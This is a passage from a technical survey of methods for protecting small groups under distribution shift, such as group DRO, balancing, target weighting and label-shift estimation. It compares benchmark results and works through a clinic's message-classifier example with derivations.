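| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.9. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by another 3.4 points but lowered the average by a further 1.6, about six times as much per point gained as balancing. On CelebA, both methods lowered the average by 2.0 points, and group DRO did 5.6 points better than balancing on the worst group. On MultiNLI, balancing lowered both accuracies, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points and lowered the average by 1.4.

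The forty-point gain applies to far fewer pictures than the two-point loss, because the groups differ greatly in size. Out of 10,000 pictures with CelebA's training mixture, about 85 show blond men. If they are the worst group under both methods, ordinary training gets about 44 of those 85 wrong and group DRO about 9. Group DRO also makes about 235 more mistakes on everyone else, or nearly seven for each mistake it avoids on blond men. By the same calculation for Waterbirds, balancing adds about eight mistakes for each one it avoids on waterbirds on land. Moving from balancing to group DRO adds about 40 mistakes for each further one avoided, although that ratio is very rough because the 3.4-point gain is only about twice its standard error.

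Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. It isn't worthwhile if the goal is to make the fewest mistakes on data like the training data. But someone who thinks a classifier shouldn't fail on half of all blond men may accept it even if the mixture never changes.

### Accuracy under other targets

Sagawa and colleagues' tables don't list every group, but the average and the worst group are enough to estimate accuracy when the worst group becomes more common. Let $a$ be the average accuracy, $w$ the worst group's accuracy and $p$ its share of the training data. Accuracy on all the other groups together is $(a - pw)/(1-p)$. If the worst group's share rises to $s$ and the other groups keep their relative sizes, overall accuracy becomes

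$$A(s) = s\,w + (1-s)\,\frac{a - pw}{1-p}.$$

The next table applies this formula, assuming the smallest group is the worst under every method. If another group is worst under some method, the smallest group does better than assumed, and the table understates that method's accuracy.

| Share of the smallest group | Waterbirds: ordinary | Balancing | Group DRO | CelebA: ordinary | Balancing | Group DRO |
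|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (about 1%) | **97.0%** | 95.1% | 93.5% | **94.9%** | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 5% | **95.7%** | 94.8% | 93.4% | **92.9%** | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 94.0% | **94.5%** | 93.3% | 90.6% | 92.0% | **92.5%** |
| 20% | 90.7% | **93.7%** | 93.1% | 85.8% | 91.0% | **92.1%** |
| 40% | 83.9% | 92.3% | **92.7%** | 76.3% | 89.1% | **91.3%** |

On Waterbirds, ordinary training is best until waterbirds on land make up about 8% of the pictures, seven times their training share. Balancing is best from there to about 33%, and group DRO above that. These ranges resemble those for the clinic's invented classifiers. The clinic expects a sixfold increase in Spanish messages. With a sixfold increase in waterbirds on land, ordinary training would still be slightly ahead, at 95.0% compared with 94.7% for balancing.

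On CelebA, balancing is never the best choice. It has the same average accuracy as group DRO but lower worst-group accuracy, so group DRO does better whenever blond men make up a larger share than they do in that average. Group DRO overtakes ordinary training when their share reaches about 5%.

None of these models had weights chosen for the target in its row. A model weighted for 10% might beat all three in that row, so target weighting probably works better than the table shows for a developer with a good forecast.

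### A better-tuned comparison

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple balancing could match group DRO if they tuned every method equally carefully. They drew 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. They included balancing by class, which needs no labels for attributes such as background or gender during training. The methods' worst-group accuracies were as follows.

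| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class balancing, by sampling | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class balancing, by subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group balancing, by sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | **72.0%** | 78.4% |
| Group balancing, by subsampling | **89.1%** | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
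| Group DRO | 87.1% | **86.9%** | **78.0%** | 69.9% | **80.5%** |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group DRO and balancing by sampling both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%. In Idrissi and colleagues' significance tests, the three methods that use group labels differed reliably only on MultiNLI.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Balancing completely removes the link between negation and contradiction but wastes much of the data. Subsampling to six equal groups keeps 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, while weighting keeps them all but reduces the effective sample size to about 27,800. Group DRO can add weight only where the loss remains high, so it can correct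 a mild problem with less extreme weights. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. To illustrate it, Idrissi and colleagues show one hand-picked pair of sentences that group DRO classified correctly and the balanced models didn't.

Class balancing by subsampling did worse on average than ordinary training. It removes examples from the larger class without regard to their group, so it can discard most of a small group in that class.

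Subsampling by group also took much less time to train, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for balancing by sampling and 39 for group DRO. On Waterbirds, it had the highest score despite training on only 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the extra data. Either way, the Waterbirds results are of limited use to a developer whose task needs every example.

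The comparison shows that balancing can match group DRO on the worst group, but it doesn't include average accuracy, so we can't tell how much accuracy either method loses on the other groups.

### Why the baselines disagree

Group DRO beat ordinary training on CelebA's worst group by 41.1 points in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison and by 7.2 points in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, then for group DRO with known groups.

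| Comparison | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | 66.4% → 77.7% | Not tested |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 87.1% | 79.7% → 86.9% | 67.6% → 78.0% | 61.3% → 69.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% → 78.6% | 62.6% → 89.0% | 66.8% → 76.0% | 63.7% → 70.6% |

On CelebA, the three group DRO scores lie within about two points of each other, but the scores for ordinary training differ by 32 points. Most of the disagreement about group DRO's benefit there is therefore about how well ordinary training can do. On MultiNLI, group DRO gains between 9 and 11 points in every comparison. This consistency makes MultiNLI the strongest evidence for group DRO among the four datasets.

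Differences in tuning probably explain much of the rest. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the batch size for their image networks and paired each penalty with one learning rate. Idrissi and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate and penalty over 50 draws, and their best ordinary CelebA model had a penalty a thousand times the usual one. Yang and colleagues used 16 draws and varied the learning rate and batch size of their image networks, but not the penalty. Choosing the best of many models by worst-group accuracy can turn up an ordinarily trained model that happens to do well on small groups, even though its training objective gives them no extra weight.

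The pretrained network also affects worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the same type of image network on Waterbirds from several starting points. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion images from Instagram. That 31-point range is wider than the gain from group DRO in any of the three Waterbirds comparisons. Last-layer retraining was less sensitive to the starting point, with scores of 80.4%, 87.2% and 87.5%. A developer who can choose a better pretrained model should try that first, since it may help small groups without lowering accuracy on large ones.

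### Choosing among trained models

The rule for choosing a final model can affect worst-group accuracy more than the training objective does. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 17.2 for balancing by sampling and 10.4 for balancing by subsampling. Group DRO then scored 65.6%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training with models chosen by worst-group accuracy. Group labels on a validation set can therefore help more than group labels on the training set, and they are much cheaper to collect because the validation set is smaller.

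A developer without group labels can still select a model by its worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules with an oracle that picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Over 12 datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the oracle's on average, while selecting by overall accuracy fell 10.2 points below. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which one class is much rarer than the other, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Selecting by worst-class accuracy probably works because the worst group often belongs to the worst class. It is less reliable when a model does well on a class overall but poorly on the examples with one attribute, and on CelebA the gap was 5.0 points.

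The labels also don't have to describe the groups exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment using lipstick as a stand-in for the gender label and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO was 78.9% accurate on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

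A developer with a known target would instead choose the model with the highest validation accuracy, weighted to match that target. None of these three comparisons used this method to choose balanced models, even with equal weights for each group. Their scores may therefore understate how well balancing works for its intended target, in which all groups have equal shares.

### Where the gains appear

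SubpopBench sorts its datasets by the main difference between training and test data. In the training data, an attribute may be spuriously correlated with the answer, a class or an attribute may be rare, or some combinations of class and attribute may be missing. In Yang and colleagues' main results, the developer has no attribute labels, so group DRO and balancing treat the classes as groups. In this setting, the algorithms consistently helped the worst group when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when an attribute was rare, and most did no better than ordinary training when combinations were missing.

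The weak results for rare attributes come partly from the missing group labels. Yang and colleagues count MultiNLI as a dataset with a rare attribute, but its three classes are almost equally common, so balancing them changes almost nothing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 64.1% with classes as groups and 76.0% with the real groups. On MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays that also has rare attributes, the same change raised it from 67.4% to 74.4%. Group labels didn't help in the same way with missing combinations. On NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for group DRO with known groups and 37.6% for ordinary training.

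Yang and colleagues report enough results to compare the objectives under more than one mixture when the groups are known. The next table gives average accuracy on the unmodified test data, balanced accuracy over groups, and worst-group accuracy, in that order. Results in the balancing column come from weighting the loss. Yang and colleagues chose these models using test-set results (oracle selection), so the worst-group figures are optimistic for every method.

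| Dataset | Ordinary | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.1 / 86.9 / 62.6 | 91.9 / 92.6 / 89.7 | 91.4 / 92.6 / 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 / 77.7 / 63.7 | 82.5 / 79.1 / 72.5 | 81.8 / 78.5 / 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 / 79.7 / 66.8 | 81.0 / 79.6 / 68.8 | 81.1 / 80.8 / 76.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 / 77.2 / 68.9 | 78.2 / 77.6 / 71.6 | 76.9 / 76.7 / 74.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 91.1 / 59.7 / 18.7 | 84.8 / 74.5 / 60.5 | 76.1 / 76.2 / 72.6 |

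The loss in average performance from protecting the worst group varies widely across datasets. On MultiNLI, group DRO was best on all three measures, so there was no loss. On MIMIC-CXR, balancing raised worst-group performance by 2.7 points without lowering the average, while group DRO raised it by 5.5 points and lowered the average by 1.3. On CivilComments, balancing beat group DRO on every measure. The task in MIMICNotes is to predict whether a patient will die, using notes from their first 48 hours in hospital. On that task, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points and lowered the average by 15.

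(SubpopBench's main table gives ordinary training 80.4% on MIMICNotes' worst group. That is hard to reconcile with the 18.7% above, which comes from a more favourable way of choosing models. The lower figure fits the other measures for the same models.)

If a target lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the test mixture to equal shares, accuracy on it is

$$(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{average}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{balanced}}.$$

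Balancing starts to outperform ordinary training at $\lambda$ = 0.36 on CelebA, but not until $\lambda$ = 0.67 on CivilComments. A developer who expects a modest shift in the identities that comments mention would therefore do better with ordinary training.

For MIMICNotes, $\lambda$ corresponds to the share of patients who died, which is about 9.5% in the data and would be 50% with equal shares. Ordinary training is the most accurate until deaths reach about 22%, balancing from 22% to 43%, and group DRO above 43%. A hospital with a death rate of 15% would get the fewest errors from ordinary training, even though that model gets fewer than one in five right in its worst group. Few hospitals would accept such a model, which shows that minimizing total errors is the wrong goal when missing a death is worse than a false alarm.

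A large loss in average accuracy doesn't always bring a large gain for the worst group. For CXRMultisite, Yang and colleagues combined X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Pneumonia is so rare in these data that a model with ordinary training reached 98.3% average accuracy by almost never predicting it, and got none of the worst group right. Balancing lowered the average to 88.0% and group DRO lowered it to 84.0%, yet both still got more than 80% of the worst group wrong.

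### False alarms

Group accuracy does not directly measure precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. In several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their least precise class. On MIMICNotes, this lowest precision was 63.1% for ordinary training, 34.8% for balancing and 25.7% for group DRO.

The accuracies that Yang and colleagues report also allow an estimate of what this means for 1,000 patients, of whom 95 die.

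| Method | Deaths predicted correctly | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 75 | 14 |
| Balancing | 59 | 36 | 116 |
| Group DRO | 73 | 22 | 217 |

Group DRO correctly predicts about 14 more deaths than balancing but raises about 100 more false alarms. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if a false alarm only means that a nurse checks on the patient, but it probably isn't if the alarm leads to a risky treatment.

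All three models were about equally good at distinguishing patients who died from survivors. The chance that a model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor was 85.3% for ordinary training, 85.2% for balancing and 85.0% for group DRO. The methods mainly changed how high a patient's estimated risk had to be for the model to predict death. The hospital could probably have achieved much the same by keeping the ordinary model and lowering this threshold, which takes no retraining and can be adjusted as the death rate changes.

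On Waterbirds, by contrast, balancing made the model better at the task. The chance of ranking a random waterbird above a random landbird rose from 91.0% to 95.8%, and the lowest precision rose from 60.7% to 77.5% along with worst-group accuracy. So worst-group accuracy and precision don't always conflict, even in the results of Yang and colleagues, who call the conflict fundamental. It is likely when a method only makes the model predict a rare class more often, but it can disappear when the method makes the model rely on better features.

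Balancing and group DRO can also distort the model's predicted probabilities. On MIMICNotes, calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) rose from 2.1% under ordinary training to 14.1% under balancing and 22.2% under group DRO. This is likely because a model trained as though half of all patients die will overestimate the risk when a tenth do. Weighting to match the real target should distort the probabilities less, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

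### Robust adaptation of tabular models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image networks and BERT. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested group DRO on a newer kind of model for tables such as census records. Their main model, TabPFN, receives labelled rows along with the row to classify and predicts by attending to some labelled rows more than others. They fine-tuned only the small component that adjusts this attention. The developer doesn't need group labels, because the method clusters the training rows within each class and treats the clusters as groups.

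In a simulation with two large and two small groups, the fine-tuning changed which rows the model relied on. A typical test row from a small group gave 23% of its attention to labelled rows from its own group before fine-tuning and 56% after. For rows from the large groups, the share fell from 97% to 64%. The method thus helps the small groups by making the model less specialised in the large ones.

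They then tested it on real data, including five standard datasets and census records from three US states. For each attribute, such as sex or race, they split the data into four groups by attribute and class, measured balanced and worst-group accuracy, and averaged the results over the attributes.

| Data | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Worst-group accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, average | 73.8% → 79.3% | 47.9% → 72.6% |
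| Arizona | 78.2% → 78.8% | 59.9% → 70.4% |
| Michigan | 77.7% → 78.9% | 63.5% → 71.9% |
| Massachusetts | 83.0% → 80.0% | 77.0% → 70.9% |

The gains on the five datasets come from the objective, since fine-tuning the same component with ordinary training left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%. The contrast was similar when the whole model was updated, with worst-group accuracy of 48.0% under ordinary training and 69.0% under group DRO.

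In Massachusetts, group DRO lowered both measures, and the worst group lost 6.1 points. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, it also lowered worst-group accuracy, from 71.9% to 66.4%. The original model was already fairly even across groups in Massachusetts, so there was less to gain. The clusters also may not match the groups defined by sex or race, so protecting the worst cluster can lower accuracy for the worst real group. A developer who uses estimated groups should therefore check the result on at least a small sample with real group labels.

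Balanced accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on the people or events that make up most of the data. In one of the five datasets, about 85% of online shopping sessions end without a purchase. A hypothetical model that gets 97% of those sessions right and 62% of the sessions with a purchase has a balanced accuracy of 79.5% and an average accuracy of about 92%. A second model that gets 88% and 84% right has a higher balanced accuracy, 86%, but an average of only about 87%. Kim and colleagues' balanced accuracy on this dataset rose from 79.6% to 85.8%, which could have come with a similar loss on ordinary traffic. A shop that expects its usual visitors would need to know each model's average accuracy on its own mix of sessions before choosing between them.

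## When the target is estimated, wrong or changing

A developer has to decide what the expected mixture is before comparing models on it. The clinic can count the Spanish messages in its inbox, but it can't count the urgent ones until someone reads and labels them. Suppose 15% of the messages at its first site are urgent, and the clinic assumes the same share at the second. It has two new classifiers to choose from.

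| Model | Routine messages right | Urgent messages right | Overall, 15% urgent | Overall, 40% urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | **92.0%** | 87.0% |
| B | 90% | 88% | 89.7% | **89.2%** |

If a share $s$ of the messages is urgent, Model A leads by $5 - 18s$ percentage points, so it is the better choice when $s$ is below 5/18, or about 28%. At the assumed 15%, it leads by 2.3 points. If the true share at the second site is 40%, it trails by 2.2 points.

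### Where a target comes from

A target can come from a census, a policy, logs of past use, or unlabelled data collected where the model will run. A target set by policy, such as equal weight for every region, is what the developer wants to optimise, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. The people who write to a clinic may differ from the people who live near it, so a target based on a census can be wrong.

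Logs describe actual users, but only those who used the existing service. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model fitted to such data still suits the whole population. If a message's chance of reaching the log depends only on its text and language, the best model for each language in the log is still the best for everyone, though the log may give the wrong group shares. If patients with emergencies tend to phone instead of writing, that chance depends on urgency, and the model's estimated risks will be wrong for the whole population. The clinic can't tell from the log alone which of these is happening, so it has to state an assumption.

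Unlabelled data from the second site avoid the problem of outdated logs. The clinic can count group shares directly when the groups are visible in the input, as with language. When the groups depend on the answer, it has to infer their shares using a classifier that makes mistakes.

### Estimating class shares with an imperfect classifier

Simply counting predictions gives a biased answer. Model A flags 75% of urgent messages and 5% of routine ones, so at a site where 40% of messages are urgent it flags 0.75 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 33%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct for these mistakes with a method called black-box shift estimation. It needs only the classifier's outputs, and it has five steps:

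1. Split the labelled data in half and train a classifier on one half.
2. Run it on the other half to measure its confusion matrix, which records how often it makes each prediction for each true class.
3. Run it on unlabelled target data and record the share of each prediction.
4. Solve for the class shares that would produce those predictions.
5. Divide the estimated shares by the training shares to get importance weights, and retrain.

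For Model A, the fourth step solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.33 \\ 0.67 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ 1-s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \frac{0.33 - 0.05}{0.75 - 0.05} = 0.40.$$

The weights are then 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67 for urgent messages and 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71 for routine ones.

The calculation assumes label shift. A fixed classifier's output depends only on the text, so if the text of urgent messages follows the same distribution at both sites, the classifier flags the same proportion of them. Its confusion matrix from the first site therefore applies at the second.

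The denominator, 0.70, determines how much the method magnifies sampling error. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled messages, holds out 500 of them, including 75 urgent ones, and runs Model A on 200 new messages. The estimate of 40% then has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 29% to 51%. The whole interval is above the 28% threshold, so even this rough estimate favours Model B. Collecting more unlabelled messages could reduce the standard error only to about 3.0 points, because the uncertainty in the confusion matrix would remain.

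Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. With $k$ classes, $n$ labelled examples and $n_u$ unlabelled ones, the estimated weights $\hat w$ satisfy, with high probability and for large enough $n$,

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log n_u}{n_u}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies of predictions and true classes. It is zero when the classifier can't separate some of the classes. The error also grows with the true weights $w$, so a developer who can choose which classes to label, and knows nothing about the target, should collect equal numbers from each.

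### When the estimate fails

If a classifier flagged urgent and routine messages equally often, the share of flagged messages would carry no information about $s$, and the denominator would be zero. Lipton and colleagues therefore use equal weights when $\sigma_{\min}$ is too small. The same problem arises when the classifier never predicts a rare class. Using predicted probabilities instead of hard decisions can solve it, as can merging classes the classifier confuses. Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If Model A flagged only 4% of the new messages, the estimated urgent share would be −1.4%, and the method would set the negative weight to zero.

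A failure of the label-shift assumption is more dangerous because the estimate can look reasonable. Suppose the urgent share at the second site is 15%, but unfamiliar wording raises Model A's false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. Model A then flags 24% of the messages, and the formula gives an urgent share of 27%. If instead the true share is 40% but Model A catches only 60% of urgent messages there, the formula gives 31%.

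More unlabelled data won't fix this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without an assumption linking the two sites, unlabelled inputs can determine the distribution of the text but not how the labels relate to it. The clinic can still run a partial check described by Lipton and colleagues, by weighting the old messages by the estimated ratios and testing whether they then resemble the new ones. A clear mismatch rules out label shift, but the messages could match even if label shift doesn't hold.

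Labelling a small random sample from the second site is often better. For a 40% share, an estimate from 100 labelled messages would have a standard error of 4.9 points, slightly lower than that from the 200 unlabelled ones, and would require no assumption about how the messages look.

Correcting the class shares can still help when the data within classes also change. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for that situation, tested methods that adapt a classifier to unlabelled target data. When class shares changed severely, popular methods often did worse than a classifier trained only on the original data. The same methods did significantly better than that baseline when the experimenters balanced the classes during adaptation and reweighted the final classifier with an estimate of the target shares.

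### Estimating more than two class shares

Another common estimator, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts from the training shares, averages the predicted probabilities over the target data to get new shares, rescales each prediction to fit them, and repeats until the shares settle. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies both estimators separately within each demographic group. It describes EM as effective when the probabilities are well calibrated, and black-box estimation as more robust when the model is misspecified. The clinic could apply either one separately to Spanish and English messages to estimate the shares of all four combinations of language and urgency.

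Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, go further and do without group labels. They give a training example with input $x$ and class $y$ the weight

$$w(x, y) = \exp\left(\theta_y^\top T(x) + \alpha_y\right),$$

where $T(x)$ holds features from a pretrained network. They choose $\theta_y$ and $\alpha_y$ so that the weighted training inputs resemble the unlabelled target inputs. Label shift is the special case $\theta_y = 0$, in which every example of a class has the same weight.

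They tested the method on Waterbirds with several targets. The hardest contained only birds on mismatched backgrounds, which make up 5% of the training pictures. Just over 80% of those pictures were in the top tenth by learned weight. A linear classifier trained with the weights beat both group balancing and group DRO on this target, although both had group labels. It also beat them on the opposite target, which had only matching backgrounds. It did less well on a target where every bird was on water.

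The weights also helped in choosing among 120 trained models. Selecting by weighted validation accuracy gave an average target accuracy of 83.0% over five targets, versus 79.8% for ordinary validation. But on birds pictured only on land, it lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.9%.

This flexibility makes the weights harder to identify. If each class can change freely, swapping two classes can leave the inputs unchanged. Maity and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if every class has a sufficiently varied set of inputs that belong to no other class. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) obtains unique weights from a different assumption about how groups and labels shift together, but its result also requires the right model and enough overlap between training and target data.

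### How much a wrong target can cost

Let $q$ be the mixture the developer assumes and $t$ the true mixture. Their total variation distance, $\varepsilon = \tfrac12\sum_g |q_g - t_g|$, is the share of the data that would have to change groups to turn one into the other. For the clinic, $\varepsilon$ = 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.

Write $S(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta) - \min_g R_g(\theta)$ for the spread in a model's group risks. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the data between groups changes the model's overall risk by at most $\varepsilon S(\theta)$, because the most harmful move takes examples from its best group and puts them in its worst. Now let $\hat\theta$ have the lowest risk on $q$, and $\theta^*$ the lowest risk on $t$. The excess risk on the true target splits into three parts:

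$$R_t(\hat\theta) - R_t(\theta^*) = \left[R_t(\hat\theta) - R_q(\hat\theta)\right] + \left[R_q(\hat\theta) - R_q(\theta^*)\right] + \left[R_q(\theta^*) - R_t(\theta^*)\right].$$

The middle part is zero or negative, since $\hat\theta$ is best on $q$. Each of the others is at most $\varepsilon$ times a spread, so

$$R_t(\hat\theta) - R_t(\theta^*) \le \varepsilon\left[S(\hat\theta) + S(\theta^*)\right].$$

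Model A has a spread of 20 points and Model B a spread of 2, so choosing A for the wrong target can add at most 0.25 × (20 + 2) = 5.5 points of error compared with choosing B. The actual difference is smaller. Between the assumed and true mixtures, A's error rises by 5.0 points and B's by 0.5, but A's error was 2.3 points lower at the assumed mixture, so A ends up 5.0 − 0.5 − 2.3 = 2.2 points worse.

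The bound covers only the effect of the wrong target. A model fitted to a finite sample may not have the lowest risk even on $q$, and this adds the estimation error discussed in the section on weighting to a known target. Maity and colleagues give a bound that includes both sources of error. Its term for wrong weights multiplies the largest possible loss by $\sum_g |q_g - t_g|$, which comes to 50 points here. Using the spreads gives a much smaller figure because neither model gets everything right in one group and everything wrong in the other.

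A wrong forecast often does less harm than either bound suggests. With only two models to choose from, it does no harm unless the assumed and true shares fall on opposite sides of 28%. When training can adjust the model smoothly, small forecast errors do little harm. In Holstege and colleagues' regression, aiming for a share that is wrong by $e$ adds $\Delta^2 e^2$ to the large-sample error, so halving the mistake cuts the added error by three-quarters.

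### Between one target and every mixture

A clinic that only partly trusts its forecast can guard against every mixture of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon r,$$

where $r$ is any mixture of the groups. This says that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of future messages will follow the forecast and the rest could come from anywhere. The risk on such a mixture is $(1-\varepsilon)R_q(\theta) + \varepsilon R_r(\theta)$. As in group DRO, the most harmful $r$ is the worst group alone, so the developer should minimise

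$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_q(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives target weighting, and $\varepsilon = 1$ gives group DRO, which guards against all mixtures of the groups. For values in between, a developer can obtain $r$ from group DRO's weight updates, then weight group $g$ by $(1-\varepsilon)q_g + \varepsilon r_g$ in the model update.

With a forecast of 15% urgent, the guarded error is $8 + 17\varepsilon$ percent for Model A and $10.3 + 1.7\varepsilon$ percent for Model B.

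| $\varepsilon$ | Highest urgent share covered | Guarded error, A | Guarded error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | **8.0%** | 10.3% |
| 0.05 | 19% | **8.9%** | 10.4% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.30 | 41% | 13.1% | **10.8%** |
| 1 | 100% | 25.0% | **12.0%** |

Model B becomes preferable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.15, where the set reaches the 28% threshold. Urgent messages are the worst group for both models, so guarding against the worst case in the set means assuming a higher urgent share. With more groups, the worst one can change during training, and the developer may not know in advance which share to raise.

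Other sets represent different kinds of doubt. A total variation ball contains every mixture within distance $\varepsilon$ of the forecast, so a group's share can rise or fall by up to $\varepsilon$. For the clinic, the ball reaches the threshold at $\varepsilon$ ≈ 0.13. An interval may be easier to discuss with the people who run the second site. If they are sure that 10% to 25% of messages will be urgent, no guard is needed, because Model A is better throughout that range.

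Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, apply the same formula to individual examples instead of groups. The worst example can have an unlimited loss, which would make the objective infinite, so they restrict the worst case to a region that contains most of the data and bound the remainder separately. They report better results than standard robust methods on stock control, house prices and CivilComments. When no data from deployment are available, they choose $\varepsilon$ on validation data, but for the clinic's problem that works only if the validation data contain a realistic range of shifts.

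### Robust training around a central mixture

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, guard against class mixtures within a fixed limit of the training shares, instead of an estimated target. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. The method updates its weights much as group DRO does, but a penalty pulls them back if they exceed the limit.

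They trained an image network on ImageNet, where the average error was about 24% but some classes had errors near 80%. They then measured each model's error on the most harmful class mixture at various distances. Their method reduced this error by about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 on validation images, so much of the improvement didn't carry over to new data. A radius of 0.1 worked best, as smaller values helped less and larger ones made training unstable.

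They also took the most harmful mixtures found for an ordinary model and trained on them as fixed targets. This didn't reduce errors on the hard classes in the same way, and it significantly increased errors on the easy ones. They suggest that training was difficult because the network had to fit the hardest images from the start. Weights that adapt during training did better in this comparison, but the fixed mixtures put most of their weight on a few difficult classes, and a realistic forecast would rarely be so extreme.

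In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) maximise the lowest accuracy over mixtures within a radius $\delta$ of a target the developer chooses. With a radius of zero, this is accuracy on the target itself, and with a large enough radius, it is worst-group accuracy. The radius is a KL divergence, which is hard to interpret directly. Around a forecast of 15% urgent, a radius of 0.05 allows the urgent share to rise to about 27%, and a radius of 0.18 allows about 40%.

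Their method leaves the network unchanged. It uses labelled validation data to find the hardest mixture $g$ in the set, then multiplies the predicted probability of each class by $g_y/\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the class's training share. If the hardest mixture is 40% urgent, a message with a 30% predicted chance of being urgent moves to 62%, which changes the decision. Because the adjustment comes after training, the clinic can reuse one network with several radii, and a perfect fit to the training data can't cancel the adjustment as it can cancel loss weights. The guarantee weakens if the original probabilities are inaccurate. Rescaling has little effect if the network gives nearly every message a probability close to 0 or 1.

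A penalty can replace the fixed radius. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) trains a speech model with the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_z \left[\sum_g z_g R_g(\theta) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z \,\|\, u)\right],$$

where $u$ gives every group an equal share. The best $z_g$ is proportional to $u_g e^{R_g/\lambda}$, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal and a small one concentrates them on the worst group. This lies between group balancing and group DRO. A developer with a forecast can replace $u$ with $q$ to get a compromise centred on the expected mixture.

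### Shrinking the set with unlabelled data

A set of distributions that is too large can make a robust model useless. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a Wasserstein ball, where distance is how far the data would have to move. With few labelled examples, a ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones. The safest classifier then gives both classes a probability of 50% for every input.

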